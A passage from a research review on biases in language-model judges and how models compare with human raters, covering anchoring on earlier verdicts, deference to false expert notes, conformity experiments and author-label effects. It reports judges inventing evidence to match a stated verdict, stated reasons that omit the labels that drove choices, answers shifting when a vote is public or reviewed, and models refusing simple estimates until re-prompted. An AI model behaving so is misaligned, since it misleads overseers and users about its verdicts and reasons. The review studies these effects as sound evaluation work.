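Past verdicts can also build up when a developer sends a judge many items in one conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models assess code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier verdicts changed the probability of an answer by about five percentage points on average, and five verdicts had as much effect as fifty. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model was unsure. Probabilities moved gradually, which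 is further reason to doubt that models generally respond in a threshold-like way.

Temkit describes the shift as toward the earlier verdicts. But such a shift would have a positive score under the paper's formula, and the average score is −0.054, so the direction is unclear. Starting a fresh conversation for each item, as Temkit recommends, prevents the shift, whichever its direction.

### Judges that can check the facts

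A judge with tools should need other people's opinions less, because it can run the code, query the database or open the files itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four such judges on about 980 pieces of work by AI agents. Automated checks had established whether each piece succeeded. Each judge assessed each piece three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process, adding a note that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

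The table pools the published counts across all five datasets.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% |

Some verdicts would probably have changed on a second run without any note, so these percentages somewhat overstate the note's effect. Sonnet may also look steadier than it is, because it had produced the work in two of the datasets. On the other three datasets, it changed 21% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Opus.

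In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work. When its prompt included the note, the judge again confirmed all 200 but failed the work, writing that it deferred to the expert.

Three people independently labelled 97 cases in which the note had overturned a correct verdict. By majority vote, they found that the judge had reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it in 73% of cases, investigated less thoroughly in 18%, and invented evidence or requirements in 9%.

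The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they investigated for longer. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that asking such a judge to investigate more won't help. But they did not control how long the judges investigated, and difficult cases probably lead to both longer investigations and more changed verdicts.

The wording of the note mattered too. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which types of error a piece of work contained. It reported many more of the named errors when a note said they were present than when a note asked it to check for them. The assertion had about half as much effect when it was attributed to a previous model judge as when it was attributed to a domain expert. This is mildly reassuring because the earlier verdict in an automated process usually comes from a model. However, even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming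 the work overturned 8% of correct verdicts across the four judges.

### Is it wrong to use an earlier score?

An earlier score is usually evidence of the work's quality, so a sensible judge should give it some weight. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) asked three models to score 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, then supplied the score that human experts had given. The models' accuracy rose in all seven setups compared, for example from 64% to 84% for Llama 3.1 405B. The models did not simply copy the supplied score. When the researchers supplied each score from 1 to 4 in turn, the models' own score matched it 32% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had ignored it.

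The experiments that found harm used earlier judgments that were either random or usually wrong. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their scores at random but presented them as real. Brown and colleagues' expert always contradicted the judge, and so was wrong about three quarters of the time, but the judge had no information that would reveal this.

Their counts also suggest when a real expert would help. Across all the work, the note led Opus to correct 150 wrong verdicts and abandon 287 correct ones. Suppose instead that the expert is right a share e of the time, whether or not Opus is right, and that Opus gives way as often as it did in the experiment. Then:

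change in the number of correct verdicts = 150 × e − 287 × (1 − e)

This is positive when e is above about 0.66, so an expert who was right 80% of the time would make Opus more accurate, even though Opus sometimes defers when it shouldn't. Brown and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they told Sonnet not to defer to stated verdicts. The share of correct verdicts it abandoned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts it corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%.

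This defence has limits. An expert's opinion should count for little once the judge has seen all 200 records in the database. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' scenario, the earlier score belongs to a previous draft, so a judge that gives it much weight penalises the new draft for faults the writer may have fixed.

Even if the judge behaves sensibly, showing it an earlier verdict can also weaken the approval process as a whole. Developers add a second check to catch errors that the first one missed. If each check misses 20% of errors, only 4% get past both when the checks are independent, but 20% do when the second always follows the first.

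Averaging the two scores has a similar problem. If the second judge gives the first score a weight of 27% when setting its own score, as GPT-4.1 seemed to do on the summary, the first score makes up about 64% of the average instead of half. A developer who wants to use both opinions would do better to hide the first score from the second judge and combine the scores afterwards, with weights chosen in advance.

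Repeated calls to one judge don't remove its bias, even if each starts with a clean prompt. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 calls on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50, which is still one judge's opinion. Sunkavalli found that one or two calls were enough for a fairly stable essay score. But the harshest of 12 judges marked essays 189 points below the human graders on a 1,000-point scale, a gap that averaging more calls would not have closed.

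## Authority and conformity experiments

Some systems show a judge several other opinions, as when a panel of models compares verdicts before settling on one. Others tell the judge who wrote the work. Researchers have tested the effect of other opinions with versions of Asch's conformity experiment, and the effect of authorship by swapping the author labels on two answers.

### Invented peers

Asch needed a room of students who had agreed to give wrong answers. With a model, the experimenter simply writes the other answers into the prompt. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, did this with BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone, and then again after six invented peers have all given the same wrong answer. The conformity rate is the share of the questions it got right alone that it gets wrong with the group.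 Llama 3.1 70B had a rate of 9.2% and Qwen2 7B a rate of 95.3%. (The measure counts any wrong answer, even one the peers did not give.)

Weng and colleagues varied the size of the majority in longer conversations, where the peers had already answered earlier questions. In the "trust" version, the peers answered the earlier questions correctly and the last one wrongly. In the "doubt" version, they did the reverse. Llama 3 70B's conformity rate in the doubt version was 69.9% when all six peers agreed and 32.6% when only three did, which Weng and colleagues interpret as conformity growing with the majority. But the majority was right on the last question, so the model erred by rejecting the majority's answer, which is nearly the opposite of conformity.

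A truthful partner made Asch's subjects much less likely to err. With Qwen2 72B, a lone dissenter had the opposite effect, and the rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9%. Weng and colleagues suggest that a single dissenting opinion can make conformity worse. Their dissenter had an odd history, however. It had answered all the earlier questions wrongly and was right only on the last, so a model that kept track had good reason to distrust it. (They report this for the trust version, although 30.0% is the rate they list for the doubt version. There the dissenter had been right before and was wrong at the end, which could also explain a rise.)

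*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a cleaner test on 23 open models, with no earlier rounds. It counts only switches from a right answer to the specific wrong answer the peers gave.

| Peers | General knowledge | Hard science | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
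| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

A dissenter who gave the right answer helped these models, but much less than such a dissenter helped Asch's subjects. A dissenter who gave a second wrong answer made almost no difference, so the benefit seems to come from seeing the right answer in the prompt rather than from seeing the group disagree. Peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers who only stated an answer.

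Some of the switches are less worrying because the model had only guessed the right answer and had no reason to keep it. Among answers that models had kept against one wrong peer, the switch rate with four peers was 14.7% for general knowledge and 34.4% for hard science. Size made no difference among these models, but they conformed less in subjects they knew better, with a correlation of −0.92 between average accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects.

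### When a judge should follow the majority

Suppose that a judge must choose between options A and B, and that its own assessment gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A. Seven peers all say B. Each peer is right 60% of the time, and they reached their answers independently. A peer is then 1.5 times as likely to say B when B is right as when A is right (0.6 ÷ 0.4). Independent pieces of evidence multiply, so:

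odds in favour of B = (1 ÷ 9) × 1.5^7 ≈ 17.1 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.9

B is now nearly twice as likely as A, so the judge should switch, even though it had been 90% confident in A and no single peer is more than 60% reliable.

If the seven peers are copies of one source, their matching answers count as only one. The odds in favour of B are then 1.5 ÷ 9, or 1 to 6, so the judge should keep its own answer.

A lone dissenter can also change the right decision. If one of the seven says A, that answer cancels one of the six for B and leaves 1.5^5, or about 7.6. This is less than 9, so the judge should stay with A. But this depends on the dissenter being reliable. If a peer who is right only 40% of the time says A, that is evidence for B, and the total returns to 1.5^7. A dissenter with a worse record makes the case for B stronger, so Qwen2 72B's behaviour in BenchForm may have been sensible.

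The judge needs fewer peers when a question has more options. On a four-option question where wrong answers are evenly spread, a peer who picks the right option 60% of the time picks each wrong one about 13% of the time, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. Two such peers who give the same answer are enough to outweigh odds of 9 to 1 against that answer.

A high conformity rate therefore doesn't show that a model is irrational. As with the mistaken expert notes, the model usually can't tell that the researcher made the peers wrong, so researchers also need to test it with peers who are right. Hussain and Nielbo tested both cases on general-knowledge questions. Models switched to the right answer on 59.6% of the questions they had missed when peers were right, and gave up 22.8% of their right answers when peers were wrong. On short factual questions, where a model has little way of checking its answer, the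 corresponding figures were 94.3% and 71.0%. The models thus followed their peers more when they knew less, which is rational according to the calculation.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from four small models. When six peers all gave the wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6% with a split group. When all six gave the right answer, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7% with the split group. This baseline exaggerates the difference between the two effects because it already favoured the right answer, which three peers gave while the other three each gave a different wrong one. The rates with unanimous peers, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer, and the models' wrong answers were probably on harder questions.

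None of these experiments compared independent peers with copied ones, although the decision in the example depends entirely on that difference. The difference matters in practice because models often make the same mistakes, as GPT-4.1 and the original classifier did on the marketing messages. A judge that treated seven similar models as independent would change its answer far too often.

### How plausible the group's answer is

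Most of the models above are small or fairly old. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They first had each model fill in a blank in a sentence 100 times. GPT-6 Luna, for example, most often described the destruction of the rainforest as "relentless". Each model then chose among four words, including its most frequent answer and a rival word. It did this 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all picked the rival word. This gives the distribution of answers with and without the false consensus.

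The effect depended on the rival word. If the model sometimes wrote that word unprompted, the word's share rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 points with ten. If the model had never written the word but it meant nearly the same as the favourite, its share rose by 30 points with ten participants. If the word gave the sentence a largely different meaning, its share did not rise. Going from five participants to ten made little difference on average.

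Asch's line-judgment task is closest to the case with no effect, because the group's answer in his task was plainly wrong. The large shifts came when both words fit the sentence, so switching did not make the model's answer worse. If the same holds for grading, a false consensus will mostly affect judgments where either answer is defensible. But the experiment used only ten sentences, and choosing a word is very different from grading an essay.

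### Who the peers are

Soffer and colleagues tested whether models' conformity depends on who their peers are when the peers' answers stay the same. They gave 12 open models tasks from nine sets, with seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models conformed 13.3% of the time when they had no information about the peers, 16.7% when the prompt put the peers in the model's own group, and 7.6% when it put them in a different one. In a human experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, the corresponding rates were 32%, 58% and 8%.

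Models conformed more with their own group even when the groups were arbitrary. Those assigned to "Group Blue" conformed 16.4% of the time with blue peers and 4.2% with green ones. Colours carry no information about accuracy, so a judge that treated its peers' answers as evidence would ignore the colours.

An ally that gave the correct answer had no clear effect when it belonged to the same group as the majority. When the ally belonged to a different group from the majority, conformity rose to 21.4% if the majority was from the model's own group and fell to 5.2% if the majority was from the other group. Where conformity rose, the model became more likely to err after reading the right answer, so it was evidently not treating that answer as evidence.

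The four models tested in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) deferred more to experts than to friends or other language models. They were told that up to nine experts, friends or language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. That answer had an even chance of being right. When it was wrong, the models agreed with nine experts on 36.5% of reading questions and 63.9% of moral questions, compared with 16.0% and 38.7% for nine language models. Friends had about as much influence as language models. These rates include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, which made up 10% to 12% of the reading questions, so nine wrong language models made little difference there.

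For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how much the opinions changed the odds of one answer against the other. Nine mistaken experts multiplied the odds of their answer by about 2,900, nine language models by about 40 and nine friends by about 10. Those changes would be justified if the opinions were independent and each expert were right 71% of the time, each language model 60% and each friend 56%. A model's odds of producing a word are not quite the same as its confidence, but on this measure the model weighted the experts' opinions no more heavily than most real experts' opinions deserve. It went wrong because the opinions were falsely labelled as coming from experts.

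Other titles and descriptions increased conformity even though they have little to do with whether someone can solve a logic puzzle. When Qu and colleagues gave one peer in a split group a title such as "team leader", the share of right answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 20.6%. When Soffer and colleagues described the peers as safety-aligned, conformity rose from 13.3% to 19.6%.

### Whether a model can want acceptance

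Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. In informational conformity, people treat others' answers as evidence. In normative conformity, they go along with the group to be accepted, or at least to avoid conflict. Asch's subjects may have had both reasons.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tried to separate normative from informational conformity by using a question with no right answer. Their prompt puts a model in a meeting of 20 people who are voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. It gives the model a private preference for one fruit and reports that several colleagues prefer the other. To test normative conformity, one version says everyone will see the model's vote, and another says the ballot is secret. To test informational conformity, they varied whether the colleagues had seen the room and noted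 its wall colour and lighting.

When there were four colleagues, four of the six models conformed more often in the public vote than in the secret one. Llama 3.1 70B did so every time. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote alone, but conformed much more when the prompt said the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B never conformed. Five of the six models conformed more to colleagues who had seen the room.

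Each rate comes from 120 runs, but most models ran with little or no randomness, so the repeats add little information. The results cover a handful of prompts about fruit.

In people, wanting acceptance normally involves some discomfort at being the odd one out. These experiments can't show whether a model feels anything similar, and Bajaj and Tiganj point out that a model in such a test faces no social penalty for disagreeing. Researchers can test a weaker sense of wanting acceptance, in which the answer depends on who will see it even when the evidence stays the same. Four of the six models meet that definition. But the prompt tells the model to act as a named employee at a meeting, and a model trained on many accounts of meetings may simply produce what such an employee would do. It may also have learned that it is polite to defer to colleagues on something as minor as a piece of fruit.

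Bito et al. looked for a difference between the two kinds of conformity in the activations of Llama 3.1 70B. Making the vote public and giving the colleagues in the prompt better information shifted the activations in different directions, at least in the earlier layers. This is weak evidence of two mechanisms, because the two changes also put different sentences into the prompt, which would produce different activations whatever their social meaning.

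For models used as judges, a definition based on behavior rather than motive is more useful. A grading prompt may well include a statement that other reviewers will see the verdict, or that the developer is evaluating the judge. The developer can test whether the statement changes the grades without deciding what motives, if any, the judge has.

### Author labels on the same answers

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt stated who had written each text, for example a human expert for one and an unknown source for the other. The researchers then swapped the labels, left the texts unchanged, and asked again. A judge that ignored the labels would choose the same text both times.

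The judges preferred texts labeled "human" to texts labeled "language model". On the stories, swapping the labels changed how often the first story won by 45 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B, 25 for Claude 3 Haiku and 7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the explanations, GPT-4o shifted by 18 points between "expert" and "unknown", 7 between "human" and "unknown", and 4 between "language model" and "unknown". Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown.

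The evidence for the full order is thin. They tested the expert label only on GPT-4o and never directly against the human label, and a shift of 4 points is only four pairs out of 100. In the raw figures from an earlier version of the study, *The Silent Judge* by Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first explanation, averaged over both arrangements of a pair of labels, ranged from 41% to 53% depending on which two labels the prompt used. Averaging should cancel any preference between the labels, so small changes of wording moved GPT-4o's choices by more than most of the labels did.

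Models sometimes defer more to machines than to humans. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models conformed to AI peers 17.4% of the time and to human peers 11.8%. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to bet on the algorithm when they had to choose. On predictions of heart disease, they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%.

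Labels probably matter most when the texts are equally good. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small judge models two paraphrases of the same summary, with false labels saying which came from a language model and which from an older summarising program. When the researchers revealed the true labels, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. This is close to a worst case, because the judges had nothing else to base a verdict on and correcting a label also encourages a judge to change its answer.

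### Reasons that leave out the label

Marioriyad and colleagues also asked each judge for a brief reason and counted how often the judge mentioned the label. When the label attributed the text to a human or a language model, no judge mentioned the label in more than 2% of cases. They tested other labels too, including the text's date and the author's education and ethnicity. The table gives some of the more striking results.

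| Judge and texts | Labels | Shift toward the first label (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | Expert / unknown | 18 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, stories | Human / language model | 45 | 1.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Written in 2025 / 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B, stories | Educated / uneducated | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B, explanations | Written in 2025 / 1950 | 32 | 57% |
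| Qwen3 235B, explanations | Black / white author | −3 | 46% |

A model can give accurate reasons and still rarely mention a label. If a label changes six verdicts in 100, accurate reasons would mention it about six times. The prompt also asked why the chosen text was better, which invites comments on the text's merits. But Gemma almost never mentioned the labels, even though a shift of 45 points means they decided at least 45 of the 100 pairs. Mentioning a label also doesn't show that it affected the verdict. Qwen3 often mentioned the author's ethnicity, which had little or no overall effect on its choices.

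People also fail to report what influenced them. Asch reported that all the subjects who gave in to the majority underestimated how often they had done so. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would.

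A judge's reasons may come about in a similar way. In Marioriyad and colleagues' format, the judge states its choice before its reason, so the written reason can't have produced the choice. Asking a model directly doesn't settle what did. When Weng and colleagues questioned two models about answers the researchers had classed as conforming, Llama 3 70B acknowledged the group's influence in 63% of cases and Qwen2 72B in 3%. Qwen2 may have been less aware of the influence, or Llama may have been more likely to accept an explanation suggested by the question.

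A developer can test whether labels affect a model judge by swapping them, running the judge again and seeing whether the verdict changes. This is a better test than asking the judge, and it can't be done with a shopper, who would remember the first choice.

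## Human raters and models given the same materials

Researchers often compare a model with published figures for people who answered different questions, sometimes decades earlier. The figure they choose can change whether the model looks more or less biased than people. Students in Asch's experiments gave in to the majority in 36.8% of their choices, but the average in later replications was 25%. A model that conformed 30% of the time would therefore look less conformist than Asch's students but more conformist than the people in the replications.

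Models' results also depend on the items. The mistake people make on the Linda problem, rating a combination as more likely than one of its parts, is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev answered the original version of a similar problem correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five other models committed the conjunction fallacy on between 0% and 10% of the items. Comparing any of these figures with a textbook rate for the Linda problem is therefore not very informative.

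A fairer comparison gives people and models the same items, instructions and answer scale, as Zhang and Ma did with their digital twins.

### Rating other people's work

Supervisors tend to give more high ratings than low ones (leniency) and to cluster their ratings around the middle of the scale. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested GPT-5-mini for both tendencies.

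The researchers first asked the model to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). It gave about 60% of them a 3 ("meets expectations") and almost never gave a 1. Published ratings from real companies look similar, but supervisors there were rating people other than these chief executives. The model may also have given so few 1s because few of the chief executives performed that badly.

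Rilke and Sliwka dealt with the second problem by redefining the scale in fifths, so that a 5 meant the best 20% of these chief executives and a 1 meant the worst 20%. GPT-5-mini put only 0.2% of them in the lowest fifth and 3.4% in the second-lowest. Its average rating was 3.57, but the true average must be 3 because the fifths are equal in size.

Only the leniency is clearly an error. A rater who knows little about an executive should guess near the middle to keep the likely error small, so the clustering may only reflect limited knowledge. But sensible guesses would still average 3. Rilke and Sliwka suspect that the model learned its leniency from texts about business leaders, which are mostly favourable, but they did not test this. When the model rated executives in groups of three or five, its ratings were more spread out, but their average rose further.

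GPT-5-mini then wrote job applications at five assigned levels of quality, and a separate copy rated them. On the ordinary scale, the copy was lenient again, mostly giving a 2 or a 3 to the applications that were meant to be worst. When it rated five applications at a time in fifths, it put about 20% in each fifth. The ratings on the ordinary scale are weaker evidence of leniency than they seem, because the assigned quality was only an instruction to the model writing the applications. If the model is poor at writing bad applications, the 2s and 3s may be accurate.

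In their last study, people and the model rated the same work. The data came from an experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka in which online workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, split across ten pages. Each supervisor saw a worker's score on one random page, along with the average and spread of all workers' scores, and estimated how many of the 100 images the worker had transcribed correctly. Some supervisors knew that their rating would set the worker's bonus, at two cents a point.

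Supervisors gave ratings 9.7 points higher when a bonus was at stake. GPT-5-mini received the same information, including the sentence about the bonus, and its ratings changed by less than 0.1 points.

It also used the evidence almost perfectly. A very good or bad page is partly luck, so the best estimate lies somewhere between the page score and the average for all workers, which was 42.5%. GPT-5-mini's ratings closely followed the line

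rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × page score

Since 0.475 × 42.5 is 20.2, this is the same as

rating = 0.525 × page score + 0.475 × 42.5

The model therefore gave slightly more weight to the page than to the average. Its ratings nearly matched the best straight-line prediction of the workers' true scores.

For a worker who got 3 out of 10 on the page, this line gives a rating of 36. The line that best fits the supervisors' ratings gives 35.5 without a bonus and 45 with one. So on average the supervisors also weighed the evidence well, but added about ten points when there was a bonus. The extra points may reflect a choice to give a stranger 20 cents rather than a misjudgment.

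Individual supervisors were much less consistent than their average. The page score and the bonus together explained 27% of the variation in their ratings and 99% of the variation in the model's. After adjusting for how misleading each page was, the model's typical error was 8.9 points smaller than the supervisors' without a bonus and 12.6 points smaller with one. Most of the model's advantage therefore came from consistency. A company could probably get much of that consistency by averaging several supervisors' ratings, but this would not remove the generosity.

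### What the objective standard changed

The executives and the image task differ in too many ways to compare directly, but Rilke and Sliwka also had GPT-5-mini rate the image workers on both five-point scales. On the ordinary scale, it was much less lenient than with the executives but still gave 56.5% of the workers a 3. With the scale defined in fifths, the leniency and the clustering both disappeared, even though the model rated one worker at a time.

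Neither a defined scale nor good data was enough alone. With the executives, the model had a defined scale but no performance data, and it stayed lenient. With the image workers and the ordinary scale, it had good data but no definition of "meets expectations", and its ratings stayed clustered. A model that scores essays for "overall quality" from 1 to 5 usually has neither a definition of the scale nor information about how other essays scored, so the executive results are probably the better guide to how it will behave.

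### Probabilities that don't add up

Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, a team that included Emmanuel Pothos asked Americans how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states, separately and in combination. For *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 the same 78 questions. They ran it once for each of 553 participants, telling it to answer as someone of that person's age, gender, education and home state, so all 553 sets of answers come from one model. To imitate human memory, they limited its context to the last seven questions and answers.

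People committed the conjunction fallacy in 58.5% of their judgments about combinations, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. People rated the combination as more likely than *both* of its parts in about 22% of judgments, but GPT-5 almost never did this. When people estimated the probabilities of Biden and Trump winning the same state, the sum differed from 100% by an average of 25 points, while GPT-5's estimates nearly always added up to 100%.

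GPT-5's training data may have included the 2020 election result, which could have made its answers more consistent. But when Imannezhad and colleagues asked about unnamed candidates in 2028, its rate of conjunction errors was even lower, at 12.9%.

These rates count any excess as an error, even a single point. When two states usually vote the same way, winning both is nearly as likely as winning the harder one, so a respondent with sound but slightly unsteady estimates will often break the rule by accident. Some of the errors by both humans and models are probably such noise. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* avoids this problem in its conjunction test by averaging the difference between the two probabilities, so that random errors in opposite directions cancel.

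Imannezhad and colleagues also looked at the mirror-image error, rating "A or B" as less likely than A or B alone. In people, the two errors were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. In GPT-5 the correlation was 0.97, which they interpret as a sign that one mechanism produces both. There may be a simpler explanation. Suppose that GPT-5's answers roughly obey the addition rule:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

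If "A and B" is then 3 points too high compared with the less likely event, "A or B" must be 3 points too low compared with the more likely one. The two errors would therefore increase and decrease together. GPT-5 made them at almost identical rates, 18.8% and 18.7%.

### Guilt ratings

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases that 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, had already assessed. Each case has an incriminating part and an exonerating part. The experiment varied which part came last, and whether the respondent rated the defendant's guilt only at the end or also after the first part. The table shows the average final rating, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).

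| Evidence read last | Ratings given | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exonerating | One | 4.54 | 3.54 | 4.79 |
| Exonerating | Two | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.75 |
| Incriminating | One | 5.38 | 4.77 | 5.02 |
| Incriminating | Two | 5.77 | 6.04 | 5.35 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave more weight to whatever they read last, although the same facts should lead to the same verdict in either order. Averaged over the two procedures, the order changed people's ratings by 1.3 points, GPT-4o's by 1.5 and GPT-5.2's by 0.4.

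The early rating pushed people further toward the evidence they read last, lowering their final rating by 0.5 when that evidence was exonerating and raising it by 0.4 when it was incriminating. But it raised GPT-4o's final rating in both cases, by 0.7 and 1.3 respectively.

Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model may anchor on its own earlier answer, but this explains only half of the result. A model that has read only the incriminating part presumably gives a high first rating, which could pull the final one up. A model that has read only the exonerating part presumably gives a low first rating, which should pull the final one down, yet GPT-4o's final rating rose most in this case.

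As with standardised effects, a model's consistency can make a small bias look large. GPT-5.2's order effect was about a third the size of people's, but its ratings of each case varied much less. Its F statistic, which compares the effect with that variation, was therefore higher, at 71 against 54 for people (in slightly different analyses).

### Moral dilemmas

In these experiments, the models' biases were mostly similar to people's or weaker. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found stronger ones. The researchers gave 285 Americans and four models from 2024 22 problems: 13 moral dilemmas and nine that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, people often prefer doing nothing to acting, a tendency called omission bias, and the models showed this bias more strongly.

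A preference for the word "no" is easily mistaken for a preference for inaction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Answering "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" looks like omission bias. But someone who also answers "no" when asked whether they would stay on the call instead of helping contradicts themselves.

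Asking the question in two wordings separates the two biases. A lean toward "no" counts toward inaction in the first wording and toward helping in the second, so averaging the two results cancels it out.

In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas in this way. The models were still biased toward inaction, and most also had a bias toward answering "no", which people did not show. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, gave the same results.

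The lean toward "no" is a fault whatever one thinks about the dilemmas, because it makes a model's advice depend on how the user words the question. The preference for inaction is harder to criticise. The dilemmas have no agreed answer, and a chatbot has good reason to be cautious when it advises strangers about assisted suicide, which is one of the topics.

Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that Cheung and colleagues found both biases in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but neither in its base model. The models therefore probably did not just learn an exaggerated human habit from their pretraining text.

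The models were more altruistic than people on the nine group problems, so GPT-5-mini's indifference to the workers' bonuses doesn't show that models generally disregard other people's interests. Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini for an estimate, whereas Cheung and colleagues asked their models what to do.

### Reviews with good and bad news

Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, took 1,000 clearly positive or negative statements from Amazon reviews and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite sentiment. Five people and 11 models judged whether each new text was positive or negative overall. People and models tended to change their verdicts on the same texts, with correlations of 0.52 for GPT-3.5, 0.61 for GPT-5-mini and higher values for several others. Adding a positive clause to a negative statement usually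 changed more verdicts than adding a negative clause to a positive one, for people and for every model except GPT-4o.

Lior and colleagues call this a framing effect, but they use the term broadly. The two wordings in the disease problem describe the same outcome, whereas the clause added here usually contains new information. A reader who learns that a good product is overpriced should think less of it, so the study is better evidence about whether models weigh mixed reviews as people do than about whether models or people are biased.

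### Same, stronger, weaker and opposite

The table sorts the main results. It leaves out the chief executives because no people rated them.

| Effect | People | Models | Model bias compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news changes more verdicts than bad news | Yes | Yes, in 10 of 11 | Same direction |
| Weight on the last evidence, GPT-4o | 1.3 points | 1.5 points | About the same |
| Weight on the last evidence, GPT-5.2 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points | Weaker |
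| Conjunction fallacy, GPT-5 | 58.5% | 18.8% | Weaker |
| Generosity when a bonus is at stake, GPT-5-mini | 9.7 points | Under 0.1 points | Absent |
| Preference for inaction | Yes | Yes, more often | Stronger |
| Lean toward "no" in dilemmas | No | Yes, in most | Stronger |
| Early guilt rating, exonerating evidence last, GPT-4o | −0.5 points | +0.7 points | Opposite |

The type of task and the age of the model could explain equally well why models in these studies were less biased than people on tasks with a calculable answer and more biased on moral questions. The weaker biases all come from GPT-5 models, while the stronger ones come from models released in 2024. The two guilt-rating results support model age as the explanation, since the newer model had the smaller order effect on identical cases.

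But newer models don't always look less biased. All ten models that Huang tested on moral dilemmas showed a measurable bias from the answer format.

### When the same text is not the same task

People and models may understand identical instructions differently. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same wording and rating scales that people had received. The models sometimes refused to answer on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences, and then needed a second prompt telling them to choose.

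In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o refused to estimate how likely doctors and nurses were to perform surgery, apparently because it interpreted a request for a rough guess as a request for a statistic. It answered after the researchers added a sentence telling it not to worry about finding a specific source. The people in the original study never saw that sentence, so the materials differed slightly. The materials also differed in the guilt-rating study, where people read the cases in Polish and the models read them in English.

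Another problem with human raters is that online workers may use a chatbot to answer. Lior and colleagues checked for this by comparing their workers with eight graduate students who had no access to a chatbot. All but one of the workers agreed more with other people than with the models, which is reassuring. But the students agreed slightly more with the models, so a person whose answers resemble a model's hasn't necessarily used one.

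### Agreement as shared error

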